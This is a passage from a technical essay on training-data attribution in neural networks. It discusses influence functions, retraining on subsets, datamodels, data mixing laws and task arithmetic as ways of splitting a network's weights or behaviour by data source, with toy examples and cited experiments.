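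For large networks, the main practical difficulty is H. With a billion weights, it has a billion billion entries, and it may not be invertible. Heo and colleagues use the usual remedies, replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out a term that can make the curvature negative, and adding a small constant along its diagonal so that an inverse exists. They also ignore curvature between layers. Within each layer they use EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the amount of curvature along each resulting direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million between them. For language models, they also project every gradient onto a small number of directions. The projected gradients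 are enough for scoring examples, but the result no longer has an entry for each weight, so it can't be subtracted from the network.

Real networks also break the assumptions of the derivation. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that it needs fully converged weights, which is unrealistic in practice. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets influence more cautiously, as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it. Under that reading, the estimate for fungi describes how the existing network would shift, while staying close to its present state, if fungus text counted slightly less.

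Most studies measure which examples affected a particular output, without forming the weight vector. They apply the inverse curvature to that output's gradient once and compare the result with each example's gradient. Grosse and colleagues (2023) did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights, far more than in any other experiment described here. To split the weights by branch, it would be simpler to apply the inverse curvature to each branch's summed gradient, once per branch. A sample of each branch's texts would be enough, since the analyst needs only their average gradient and the branch's share of the training data.

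Influence scores can be misleading even when they are computed at large scale. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that some studies of pretraining data did not explicitly check whether high-scoring examples have the property that matters for the behaviour. An example might score highly because of another feature that tends to occur with that property. The study therefore trains one model with the relevant data and one without it, to confirm that the data caused the behaviour, before judging whether influence functions can find that data. The same check would be useful for branches.

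### Interactions between branches

Adding up influence estimates ignores redundancy. As Tailor and colleagues explain, near-duplicate examples count several times over. Heo and colleagues correct for this in the behaviour while leaving the estimated weight shifts as they are. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, with gradient ∇f and curvature H_f at the trained weights. If removing a group shifts the weights by δ, then to second order

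change in f = ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

Suppose that δ is the sum of a shift for plants and a shift for animals. Multiplying out the last term gives one piece for plants alone, one for animals alone and one for the pair:

interaction = δ(plants)ᵀ H_f δ(animals)

In the toy network with two weights in a row, removing plants shifts the weights by (−1, 0) and removing animals shifts them by (0, −1). Each removal lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the first-order estimate for removing both is a fall of 2. Adding the interaction of +1 gives the correct fall of 1. The shifts in the weights are additive, so the interaction comes entirely from how the network combines the weights.

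If f is a loss that curves upwards, the interaction is positive for examples that push the weights in similar directions. Heo and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label but help more together than separately if their labels differ, because the classifier can learn from them where the boundary lies.

They tested the formula against retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from simple classifiers of handwritten digits to ResNet-9, an image-recognition network. For each combination they chose 50 groups of examples that the model treated similarly, retrained from scratch without each group, and measured the change in test loss. Most groups had 400 examples. The corrected estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the ordinary influence function. On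 the harder cases the ordinary version was close to useless, and TracIn and TRAK performed about the same. These tests are more relevant to branches than the usual ones with random subsets, since a branch is also a group of similar examples. But 400 examples are less than 1% of the handwritten-digit training set, so the results don't show that the formula works for a branch that makes up half the data.

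A 2020 method by Basu, You and Feizi applies the second-order correction to the weights instead. It follows the curve of the retrained weights as ε changes. This is closer to the target equation because the result includes interaction terms that are themselves weight vectors. In the one-weight network, the correction improves the estimate for plants from −0.152 to −0.164, and the true value is −0.165. In neural networks, however, the retrained weights may not change smoothly with ε. Heo and colleagues found the correction unstable, and adding it to their own formula either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. They also report that Basu and colleagues saw worse results on non-linear models. At present, interactions in behaviour are easier to estimate than interactions in the weights.

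Heo and colleagues next used their formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. For each of seven tasks, they picked 5% of about 270,000 examples, adding one at a time and lowering the scores of any that resembled those already chosen.

| Way of choosing the data | Average score over seven tasks | Score on grade-school maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 |
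| At random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| Ordinary influence function | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 61.09 | 58.44 |

The ordinary influence function did worse than random choice on average, apparently because it often picked near-copies. The corrected version gave the best result on five of the seven tasks. Both methods took about 31 GPU-hours, so the correction adds almost no computation. The results show that interactions are large enough to matter in a fairly large model, although choosing useful data is easier than predicting the exact effect of removing it.

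Interactions matter in pretraining too. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) predicted how well a language model with 50 million weights would do after training on different subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their predictor adds up each example's relevance to the test and adjusts for overlap. To measure overlap, it represents each example by a short vector and takes the squared length of the vectors' sum, which is large when many of the vectors point the same way. The vectors come from the model's last layer, so they take little compute, but they do not give a part for each weight. Averaged over five benchmarks, the predictor's rank correlation with actual retraining was 0.361 with the overlap terms and 0.086 without them, compared with 0.174 for TracIn.

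The full version's advantage over the additive one depended on how much data the subset left out. On one science benchmark, when the subset kept only 20% of the data, the additive version had a correlation of −0.292 and the full version 0.516. When it kept 99%, both scored 0.210. Min and colleagues explain that the effect of removing very little data is nearly additive anyway. By contrast, removing one of a few broad branches might take away a large fraction of the data.

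### Differentiating through the whole run

Influence functions are computed only at the end of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the corresponding slope for the training run itself. They multiply each example's loss by a number, which is 1 in the actual run and 0 if the example is missing, and compute how the final output changes as each number changes.

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the sensitivity of the output to each final weight. At the last step, it uses this sensitivity to work out how much each example in the batch affected the output through that step. It then converts the sensitivity to the final weights into the sensitivity to the weights one step earlier, and repeats the process until it reaches the start. Adding up an example's effects over all the steps gives the exact slope. A change that later training reversed counts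 for little in this total, unlike in the sum of updates.

This makes a difference when training stops early. In the network where each branch has its own weight, the fungi weight has reached −0.66 at T = 20, so removing fungus text raises it by 0.66. The influence function assumes that training has converged and predicts a rise of 1.34. The slope through the run gives 0.54, which is much closer but not exact because, like the influence function, it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset.

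Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of examples and retraining with the same starting weights and data order. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. The best existing method reached 0.25 on ResNet-9, and existing methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The Gemma experiment covered only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The predictions became less accurate as the removed fraction rose towards 20%. The effect of removing a branch could be harder to predict than that of removing a random set of the same size, because a branch's examples tend to push the weights in the same direction.

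Each output to be explained needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. But as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one pass gives predictions for removing any subset of the training data, so it covers every choice of branches. This is worthwhile for a few outputs of a small model. For a large language model, using several times the pretraining compute to explain one output would be prohibitive.

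A backward pass explains one output, but it doesn't give a branch's effect on every weight. For that, the calculation can run forwards, with one vector d(b) per branch that starts at zero and changes at every step of plain gradient descent:

new d(b) = old d(b) − α × G(b) − α × H × old d(b)

H is the curvature of the batch's loss at the current weights. Without the last term, d(b) would be the sum of updates. The last term accounts for how the branch's earlier changes affect later steps, and if training converges, d(b) settles at the influence-function estimate with its sign flipped. This term needs roughly two gradient calculations per branch at every step, so training with twenty branches would take dozens of times as much computation. The vectors also have the same drawback as influence estimates, which is that they add up to zero at convergence.

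Either direction requires smooth training, where a small change in the data weights changes the slope only a little. Many standard training setups are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth variant can take work. Their simple workaround is to start measuring after a few hundred steps, which leaves those first steps unexplained. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the method while a model was acquiring a capability and also found that whether the scores were valid depended on the training recipe. Over a full run, the sensitivities also grew until they overflowed. Each score describes only the run that produced it, so a ranking of blocks of data may not hold for a second run with a different random seed.

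## Retraining on subsets to measure interactions

Gradient-based estimates extrapolate from a single training run. An analyst can instead measure interactions directly by training a network on every combination of branches and applying inclusion–exclusion, as in the one-weight example. This works for a single weight or a behaviour score, such as the log-probability of the correct answer to a question, because the uniqueness proof by Heidari and colleagues covers both. To split the whole weight vector, the analyst repeats the arithmetic for every weight, which needs no extra training.

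The number of runs doubles with each added branch, from 8 for three branches to 1,024 for ten and about 16.8 million for 24. Random variation between runs also makes the terms for larger sets of branches harder to measure. The term for a set of k branches adds and subtracts 2^k results, so if runs vary independently with standard deviation s, the term has standard deviation s√(2^k), which is 2s for a pair and 8s for a set of six. Reducing the standard deviation of a six-branch term to s would require training 64 networks on each of the 64 combinations.

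### Why weights from separate runs can't simply be subtracted

Suppose a small network has a layer of two neurons. In one run, the first neuron learns to respond to plants and the second to animals, with outgoing weights of 2 and 5. In another run, on slightly different data, the neurons' roles are swapped, and their outgoing weights are 5 and 2. If the incoming weights are also swapped, the two networks compute exactly the same function. Subtracting the first run's outgoing weights from the second's still gives differences of 3 and −3, and inclusion–exclusion would assign these to whichever branch one of the runs lacked.

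A layer of 4,096 neurons has more than 10^13,000 equivalent orderings. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Separate training runs can also reach solutions that differ in behavior. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples, drastically changed how a trained network behaved.

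Starting every run from the same weights reduces the problem, because each neuron is then more likely to develop similarly across runs. This approach should work best when training changes the weights only slightly, as fine-tuning usually does. An analyst can also align two trained networks before subtracting their weights, by searching for the order of one network's neurons that brings its weights closest to the other's. This removes differences in neuron order, but it can't make the networks match if they solve the task in different ways.

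Reordering a network's neurons does not change its behaviour score, and the average score over several seeds is still meaningful. Averaging the weights of two networks with swapped neurons, however, may give a network that works badly. This is the main reason most studies that retrain on subsets split a behaviour rather than the weights. Such a split can predict the effect of deleting a branch, but it does not give the developer a vector to subtract from the network.

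### Linear datamodels

A datamodel is a formula that predicts the outcome of training from a list of which examples were in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues used the simplest kind, in which every example has a fixed contribution:

predicted score = constant + sum of the contributions of the included examples

Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the photographs. Each run took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so all of them took about two months of processor time. At the same speed, training on every combination of 24 branches would take nine years. For each test photograph they recorded the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They fitted a separate formula for each test photograph, with a penalty that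 pushed most contributions to zero.

The formulas predicted the results for new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. To make these results reliable, the researchers averaged the margins of 100 networks trained on each half. The correlation pools results from different test photographs, so it partly reflects that some are easier than others, but there was also a strong linear relation for individual photographs. In a harder test, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen photographs from the full training set and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. For about half of the test photographs, removing about 200 specific training photographs was enough to make the network misclassify them.

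This is strong evidence that small removals behave additively. But 1,280 photographs are only 2.6% of the training set, and a random half contains about half of every class, so neither test resembles deleting a whole branch. Formulas fitted to runs on 10%, 20% and 75% of the data also differed in which removals they predicted well, which would not happen if the effects were perfectly additive.

A linear formula can't represent the interactions in the one-weight network. The best linear fit to the network's eight results has a constant of 0.23 and contributions of 0.30 for animals, 1.83 for plants and −0.78 for fungi. Each contribution is the branch's average effect over the four combinations of the other two. The fit accounts for 54% of the variation between the results. It predicts a weight of 1.57 for the network trained on everything, but the actual weight is 1.10.

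The CIFAR-10 networks presumably contain interactions too, but 300,000 results can't determine a separate term for each of the about 1.25 billion pairs of training photographs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by assuming that few interactions matter and that a large interaction usually comes with large terms for smaller subsets of the same items. It fits a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and then extracts the largest interactions from the trees.

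Butler and colleagues applied the method to the published CIFAR-10 runs for 60 test photographs. The training photographs in each redundant group looked very much alike. The complementary groups often mixed classes, for example when photographs from two classes helped set the boundary between them. The evidence is a set of pictures, and they report no measure of how well the trees predicted new runs. They call their rule for finding complementary pairs a heuristic, and for one photograph of a frog it wrongly picked out bird photographs that were redundant. Their evidence that large interactions contain smaller ones comes from hiding words and image patches in a network's input, which may not work the same way as removing training data.

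### Why high-order interactions can be compact

Heidari and colleagues make a different assumption, which suits branches better. Let z₁ be 1 if group 1 is in the training data and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other groups. Two groups are complementary if a question needs a fact from each. The score is then z₁z₂, so neither group achieves anything alone and the interaction term is +1. Two groups are redundant if they teach the same fact. The score is then

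1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

so each group is enough alone, and the interaction term is −1.

Suppose a question needs two facts, and three groups teach each fact. The score is a product of two brackets, one per fact. Even in this ordinary case, multiplying out the product gives 49 terms, including a six-way interaction. An analyst who stopped at pairs or triples would leave out many of these terms, although the unexpanded product fits on one line.

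The tensor network datamodel keeps the products instead of multiplying them out. One version predicts

score = sum over r from 1 to R of [product over all groups j of (a_rj + b_rj z_j)]

where fitting sets the numbers a_rj and b_rj. With 24 groups and R = 16, this formula has 768 numbers, while the full expansion has about 16.8 million, and it can still represent interactions among all 24 groups. A second version, the tensor train, has two small matrices for each group, one for when the group is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies the chosen matrices in a fixed order.

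Heidari and colleagues prove that if each question needs all of a certain set of groups, the sum requires at most one product per question, however many groups each question needs. Redundancy can double the number of products for each fact that has several sources, so the example with two facts, each with three sources, needs four products. A tensor train handles the same example with matrices no larger than 2 × 2 if each fact's sources are adjacent in the order. The length of the formula therefore depends on the number of separate requirements and how they overlap, and much less on how many groups interact at once. It could still grow large for a language model with many questions that draw on different combinations of branches.

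### The 24-group experiment

The test used a reasoning task in arithmetic modulo 31. Each relation adds a fixed amount to a number, and a question gives a starting number and three relations to apply in turn, as in 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13, 13 + 3 = 16. Every network learned one of the three relations from background data. Three interchangeable groups taught each of the other two, so the ideal score had the 49-term structure described above.

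For each subset of the 24 groups, the researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for 1,000 steps and measured the average log-probability of the correct final answer. They fitted several kinds of datamodel to 512 or 1,024 random subsets, then tested them on 256 others. The prediction errors in the table are fractions of the variance, so an error of 1 is about as good as always guessing the average, and 0 is perfect. The last column shows how far off the predictions were, in log-probability, when the researchers removed every group that taught one of the relations.

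| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for removing all sources of a relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Up to pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Up to triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Smooth kernel, a standard non-linear method | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

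With 1,024 subsets, only 0.0061% of those possible, the tensor train's error was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's. Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear datamodel, which suggests that its errors came from its form rather than from too few runs. Adding terms for both pairs and triples made the prediction for removing a whole relation worse than adding terms for pairs alone, presumably because a formula with over 2,000 terms fitted noise.

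The researchers designed the task to contain the structure that their method is meant to detect, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about ordinary training data. Even on this task, the error depended on how the products were arranged. A third kind of tensor network, which combines the groups in a tree, had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear version.

Removing one group at a time can be very misleading, as a twelve-group version of the task shows. Two groups taught each relation, and the training program used only one copy of identical examples, so removing any one group left the training data unchanged and had zero effect. Removing both groups that taught a relation ruined the network's answers. With 160 new subsets, the tensor train was much better than the triples formula at identifying which sets of three groups together taught all the relations, with an average precision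 of 0.762 against 0.318. With 48 or 64 subsets, the triples formula was slightly better.

The tensor train found the interactions but was no better than the triples formula at choosing data. When each datamodel ranked sets of four groups by predicted score, the triples formula's top three sets always covered every relation, and the tensor train's did so 98% of the time. A simpler formula may be enough for a developer who only wants a good training set.

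Heidari and colleagues also give a small example of reducing such a formula to one number per group. Suppose that answering a question requires at least one of groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value is ¼, so the values for any two groups add up to ½. But four of the six pairs are enough to answer the question, and the other two are not. In an eight-group version of the reasoning task, the kernel datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the real results, compared with 0.386 for predictions made by adding up its Shapley values.

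### Fine-tuning and changes during training

The gains were smaller in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on facts that linked sports with kinds of music. Each of ten small groups of documents could be present or absent, and the 96 fine-tuning runs covered 88 combinations. On combinations it had not seen, a linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance, and a single sum-of-products formula explained 66.8%. Averaging several such formulas raised this to 73.4%. The formula with pairs explained only 56.5%, less than the linear datamodel, probably because it had to learn 45 pairwise terms from so few runs. The results also varied with how the runs were divided, with standard deviations of 5 to 11 percentage points, so the 9-point difference between the linear datamodel and the single sum-of-products formula is not large.

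In a test on news classification, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on all 256 combinations of eight groups, and repeated this for six adapter sizes and three seeds. Given 128 of the results, the tensor train estimated Shapley values with a typical error of 33%, compared with 36% for the linear datamodel. KernelSHAP, an established method designed for Shapley values, had an error of 12%. Across all the budgets they tried, the smooth kernel and formulas limited to low orders did better than the tensor networks. They had not expected ordinary text classification to have the structure that favours their method.

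Interactions can also be large in learners much simpler than a deep network, which fits the one-weight example. Another news test used a classifier that does little more than count words, with ten groups made by splitting four classes of articles. When both were fitted to half of the 1,024 combinations of groups, the linear datamodel had an error of 0.479 and the sum of products had an error of 0.014.

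The most informative experiment for the proposal measured how interactions changed during training. The network learned to work out arithmetic expressions step by step. The researchers sorted the training expressions by number of operators (two, three, four or five) and split each category randomly in half, giving eight groups. They trained networks on all 256 combinations of these groups with three seeds and tested each network every two epochs (passes through its data). On test expressions with five operators, the best additive formula left about 66% of the variance in accuracy unexplained at one point in training, but only about 22% at the end.

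The two halves of the five-operator data switched from complementary to redundant during training. While the network was learning to solve such expressions, having both halves helped more than the sum of their separate effects. By the end, having both raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points less than that sum, on average. The researchers divided the data at random, so the halves differed only by chance. Half the data was probably too little at first and nearly enough later. An interaction term therefore describes a pair of branches at a certain point in training, and a longer run can reverse its sign.

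### Unlearning whole corpora

Retraining a large language model without one of its main sources is expensive, so Zhao, Du and colleagues tried to make a trained model forget a source instead (*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, 2024). They used Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and chose 48 datasets, including books, Wikipedia, the code site GitHub, 15 programming languages and 17 kinds of algorithm.

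For each dataset, they ran gradient descent backwards to make the model worse at predicting that text. Whenever the model also became worse at predicting other text, they trained it on other text until it recovered. They stopped when the model predicted the target text no better than the original model predicted the same text cut into pieces and shuffled.

Zhao, Du and colleagues tested the method by removing Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics, from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics and from 5.5 to 7.8 on chemistry. It rose less on history (5.4 to 6.1) and linguistics (5.9 to 6.0). They saw this as a sign of precision, because perplexity rose more on subjects more closely related to mathematics.

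Another possible explanation for the result is that running the gradient backwards damages anything that uses the same weights. A model that had never read Wikipedia's mathematics articles would still know English and would have met mathematics elsewhere, so it would probably predict these articles much better than shuffled text. The unlearned model may therefore be worse at mathematics and physics than a retrained one. The researchers did not check their results by retraining, but they mention training a model from scratch as future work.

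They then removed the 48 datasets one at a time and measured 31 benchmarks. Removing the books lowered 16 kinds of ability by more than removing the average dataset did, and removing the GitHub data did so for 14. To study joint effects, they compared the patterns of losses from different datasets. The patterns for economics, quantitative finance and statistics papers had correlations above 0.95, which the researchers took to mean that these sources could largely replace one another. The correlation was −0.07 between Wikipedia and ArXiv, and −0.58 between Wikipedia and low-rated answers from the Stack Exchange forums.

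None of these correlations measures an interaction. Suppose that removing either of two sources lowers a maths score by 2 points. Removing both could lower it by 2, 4 or 10 points, and the correlation would be the same in each case. If the sources could replace each other, removing only one might barely change the score. To measure the interaction, the researchers would have had to remove both sources from the same model.

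### Removing code or mathematics before training

Controlled retraining gives stronger evidence about large branches. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 10 trillion tokens of text in seven categories and trained language models from scratch on three versions of it, one complete, one without pure code, and one without mathematics. They counted only standalone programs as pure code. Text that mixed code with explanations or derivations had its own category, which stayed in all three versions.

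The models trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower overall on mathematics benchmarks than those trained without it, though they were much better at programming. Mathematics text raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17.30%. The researchers concluded that the categories compete and do not contribute additively.

These effects are large, but each comparison kept the total amount of training text the same, so when the researchers removed one category, they increased the others in proportion. If code made up a fifth of the text, removing it would give the model a quarter more of everything else, including mathematics. The model might then do better at mathematics just because it has read more of it, even if code does no harm. Zhao, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the effect of replacing one category with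 more of the others. That is the relevant effect for a developer with a fixed training budget, but an analyst who wants to know what code contributes to the weights would need another run that removes code without adding other text.

*Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) reports interference in a smaller experiment, in which the researchers added text instead of substituting it. They further trained a language model on writing about climate. When they added synthetic and web text to academic papers, the score on a task about companies' commitments and actions fell from 71.8 to 67.1, although the effect of the synthetic text varied widely between tasks.

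Varying a category's share shows more than removing it, but the results can be inconsistent. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained with 25%, 35% and 45% code. In models with about a billion weights, the share of code correlated negatively with scores on two tests of whether one text answers or supports another (−0.53 and −0.68), but weakly and positively with scores on a third, similar test (0.25). The paper warns that effects of the mixture in small models may not carry over to larger ones, so an analyst who retrains a small model to save compute may get a result that doesn't explain the large one.

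### Data mixing laws

Developers choose the proportions of their training text with data mixing laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from the shares of the categories. They are a kind of datamodel for branches, with shares in place of presence or absence. Because shares add up to one, they always describe trading one branch for another. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares four of them. With h_j for the share of category j, two of them are

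linear: loss = w₀ + sum of w_j h_j

exponential: loss = c + k × exp(sum of t_j h_j)

where fitting sets all the other symbols. A third law predicts the loss on a category from that category's own share and the total amount of text, so it has no place for help from other categories. The fourth adds up contributions from all the categories and takes the reciprocal of the sum.

The exponential law produces interactions automatically, while the linear law has none. Suppose c is zero, the loss is 1, and each of two changes to the mixture would halve the loss. Together the changes cut the loss to 0.25, a fall of 0.75, while the separate falls add up to 1. But the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.69 for each change and by 1.39 for both together, so on that scale the interaction disappears. Whether two branches interact therefore depends partly on the score. An analyst who finds a large interaction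 term in one score should check whether a simple change of scale removes it.

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) proposes a law in which the benefit of a bigger network or more training text depends on the data mixture. Under this law, the best proportions and each branch's contribution both change with the amount of compute. The paper also tests letting the mixture change the exponents, which determine how quickly the loss falls as networks and datasets grow, but this never improved the fit much.

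*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that exponents do depend on the mixture. It predicted scores on benchmarks, not only losses on text, which may explain the difference. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the exponent for the amount of data was 0.45 with a full mixture and 0.18 without code. With these exponents, ten times as much text cuts the reducible part of the loss to 35% with code, but only to 66% without it. Removing code therefore has a proportionally larger effect the longer the model trains.

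Their study is also the most direct attempt to estimate interactions between pairs of pretraining categories. They used 52 published language models, with 70 million to 20 billion weights, and sorted the models' training text into eight categories. Their formula treats a pair of categories that work well together as if it added extra training text. The scarcer category limits this bonus, which is zero if either category is missing. The largest coefficients were 2.55 for code with science and 2.40 for code with mathematics. The size of the bonus also depends on the benchmark, so these coefficients are not benchmark points.

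Hamidieh and colleagues describe the coefficients as associations because the models came from different groups, differed in more than their data, and used data mixtures that varied in only a few independent ways. They then trained new models on the mixtures that the formula rated best and worst, and the formula ranked the results correctly. This supports using the formula to choose data, but a formula can rank mixtures correctly even if some of its pairwise coefficients are wrong.

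Their result for code and mathematics seems to conflict with the 14.38% loss that Zhao, Fang and colleagues found, probably partly because the two studies defined code differently. Zhao, Fang and colleagues argue that the benefits in earlier studies may have come from texts that combine code, explanation and mathematics, which they kept in every version. The two studies also measured different things, since a pair can have a positive interaction even if adding one of the two lowers the score overall.

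Measuring this interaction directly requires four training runs: one with both code and mathematics, one with only code, one with only mathematics, and one with neither. Hamidieh and colleagues did controlled runs that left out code or left out both, but they list none that left out only mathematics. Zhao, Fang and colleagues left out each category separately, but never both.

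## Training on each branch separately and adding the changes

An analyst can test whether branches contribute additively with one training run per branch and one on all the data. They copy one starting network, train each copy on a single branch, and subtract the starting weights from each result. If the branches contribute additively, these changes add up to the change in a network that started from the same weights and trained on everything. For twenty branches, this takes 21 runs, while retraining on every combination takes about a million. In the target equation, each change is a single-branch part, and the gap between their sum and the jointly trained network's change is the total of all the interaction terms.

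The starting network has usually finished most of its training, so the copies' weights stay close enough together to subtract directly.

### Where the interactions come from

An interaction can appear as early as the second training step. Suppose joint training minimises the sum of a loss for branch A and a loss for branch B, each multiplied by its branch's share. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of these losses at the starting weights, and H_A and H_B the losses' curvatures there. The first joint step, of size η, changes the weights by −η(g_A + g_B), which is exactly the sum of the first steps of the two separately trained copies.

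The second step starts from different weights in each run. In the joint run both branches have moved the weights, so the gradient has changed by −η(H_A + H_B)(g_A + g_B). In the copy trained on A, the gradient has changed by only −ηH_A g_A. After two steps the total changes are

joint run: −2η(g_A + g_B) + η²(H_A + H_B)(g_A + g_B)

copy A: −2ηg_A + η²H_A g_A

copy B: −2ηg_B + η²H_B g_B

Subtracting the two copies from the joint run leaves

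interaction term = η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

This is exact if the curvature is constant. Otherwise there are also smaller terms, of order η³ and higher. The product H_A g_B measures how much A's gradient changes when the weights move along B's gradient.

In the one-weight network, two steps of size 0.1 move the weight from 0 to 0.1719 in the copy trained on animals and from 0 to 0.0478 in the copy trained on plants. These changes add up to 0.2197, while joint training on the two branches moves the weight to 0.2168. The difference of −0.0029 is the interaction. It arises because, in joint training, each branch has already moved the weight part of the way towards the value that best fits the other.

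The term vanishes when each branch moves only weights that do not affect the other branch's loss, as in the network where every branch has its own weight. Perpendicular gradients do not guarantee that it vanishes. Suppose plant text moves one weight, animal text moves another, and the network's predictions on plant text depend on the product of the two. The gradients can be perpendicular at the start, but the gradient from plant text changes as soon as animal text moves the second weight.

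The same two products determine whether the order of training matters. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) compares a step on A followed by a step on B with the reverse order. The results differ, to leading order, by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). This difference is zero for two identical branches, even though they are completely redundant. Showing that the order makes no difference therefore doesn't rule out an interaction.

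As a run gets longer, the interaction term grows faster than the total change in the weights. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values, the interaction term after T steps is T(T − 1)/2 times its size after two steps. A run of 100 steps moves the weights about 50 times as far as a run of two, but its interaction term is 4,950 times as large.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for any number of branches. The theorem applies when every step uses the whole dataset, so one epoch is a single step and the separate changes add up exactly to the joint change. From the second epoch on, the sum differs from the joint change by an amount proportional to η². The paper's upper bound on this difference grows roughly with the square of the number of branches and the square of the number of epochs. The theorem does not cover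 Adam. Adam's first step ignores the size of the gradient, so if two copies move a weight in the same direction, their changes add up to twice the change in the joint run.

Some measurements suggest that the cross terms start out fairly small in pretrained networks. In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly a domain's gradient changed along its own direction and along another domain's gradient. Across four domains of text, the change was consistently larger along its own direction. The weight changes from separate training were also close to perpendicular. But a small effect per step can build up over thousands of steps.

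In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) found a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.10 between the weight changes of two copies of Qwen3-8B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Random vectors with this many entries are also nearly perpendicular, so McClendon checked that the cosine was higher than random changes would give. McClendon also cites earlier work that found substantial overlap in the most important directions despite a small overall cosine.

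### Adding or averaging

Most experiments on language models average the changes instead of adding them. Each copy trains on its branch for as long as the joint run lasts, and then

merged weights = starting weights + sum of (share of b × change in copy b) over all branches b

This split still has no interaction terms. Each branch's part is its share times the change in the copy trained on that branch. Whether this is better than plain addition depends on how the branches use the weights.

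When all three branches share one weight, the converged copies reach 1, 3 and −2. Adding them gives 2, while the share-weighted average gives 1.10, which exactly matches joint training. When each branch has its own weight, joint training reaches (1, 3, −2), and adding gives exactly the same values. Averaging gives (0.90, 0.24, −0.04), which loses almost everything the network learned from fungus text. Real networks presumably contain both kinds of weight. Researchers who add changes usually multiply the sum by a factor tuned on test performance, so that the result falls somewhere between the sum and the average.

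Averaging therefore has two sources of error, and Wang, Tian and colleagues derive both. The first is the cross terms. The second arises even if the branches do not interact, because a copy trained only on fungi soon learns most of what it can from fungus text, and averaging then scales its weight changes down to 2% of their size. In the joint run, fungus text moves the weights more slowly but keeps moving them until it has had its full effect.

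### Task arithmetic and Branch-Train-Merge

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), by Ilharco and colleagues, popularized adding weight changes. They defined a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning on one dataset, minus the weights before. Adding several task vectors to the original network produced one network that could do all the tasks, sometimes better than the networks fine-tuned on each task alone. They also subtracted task vectors to make a network worse at a task, and formed analogies by adding the difference between two vectors to a third.

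A task vector for fungus text is the closest existing thing to the fungi part that the LessWrong comment imagined. But researchers invented task vectors to edit networks with little compute, so they judged the sum by how well the edited network performed. For the proposal to work, the sum must match a particular network trained on all the data.

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to language models by training a separate expert model for each domain, such as scientific or legal text. Each new expert started from the existing ones. With the same amount of training compute, the collection predicted text better than a single ordinary model, and the advantage grew with the number of domains. Random divisions of the data did not work well, so the experts had to differ in subject. This makes domains a sensible choice of branch, but the method builds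 a collection of models and does not split the weights of any one of them.

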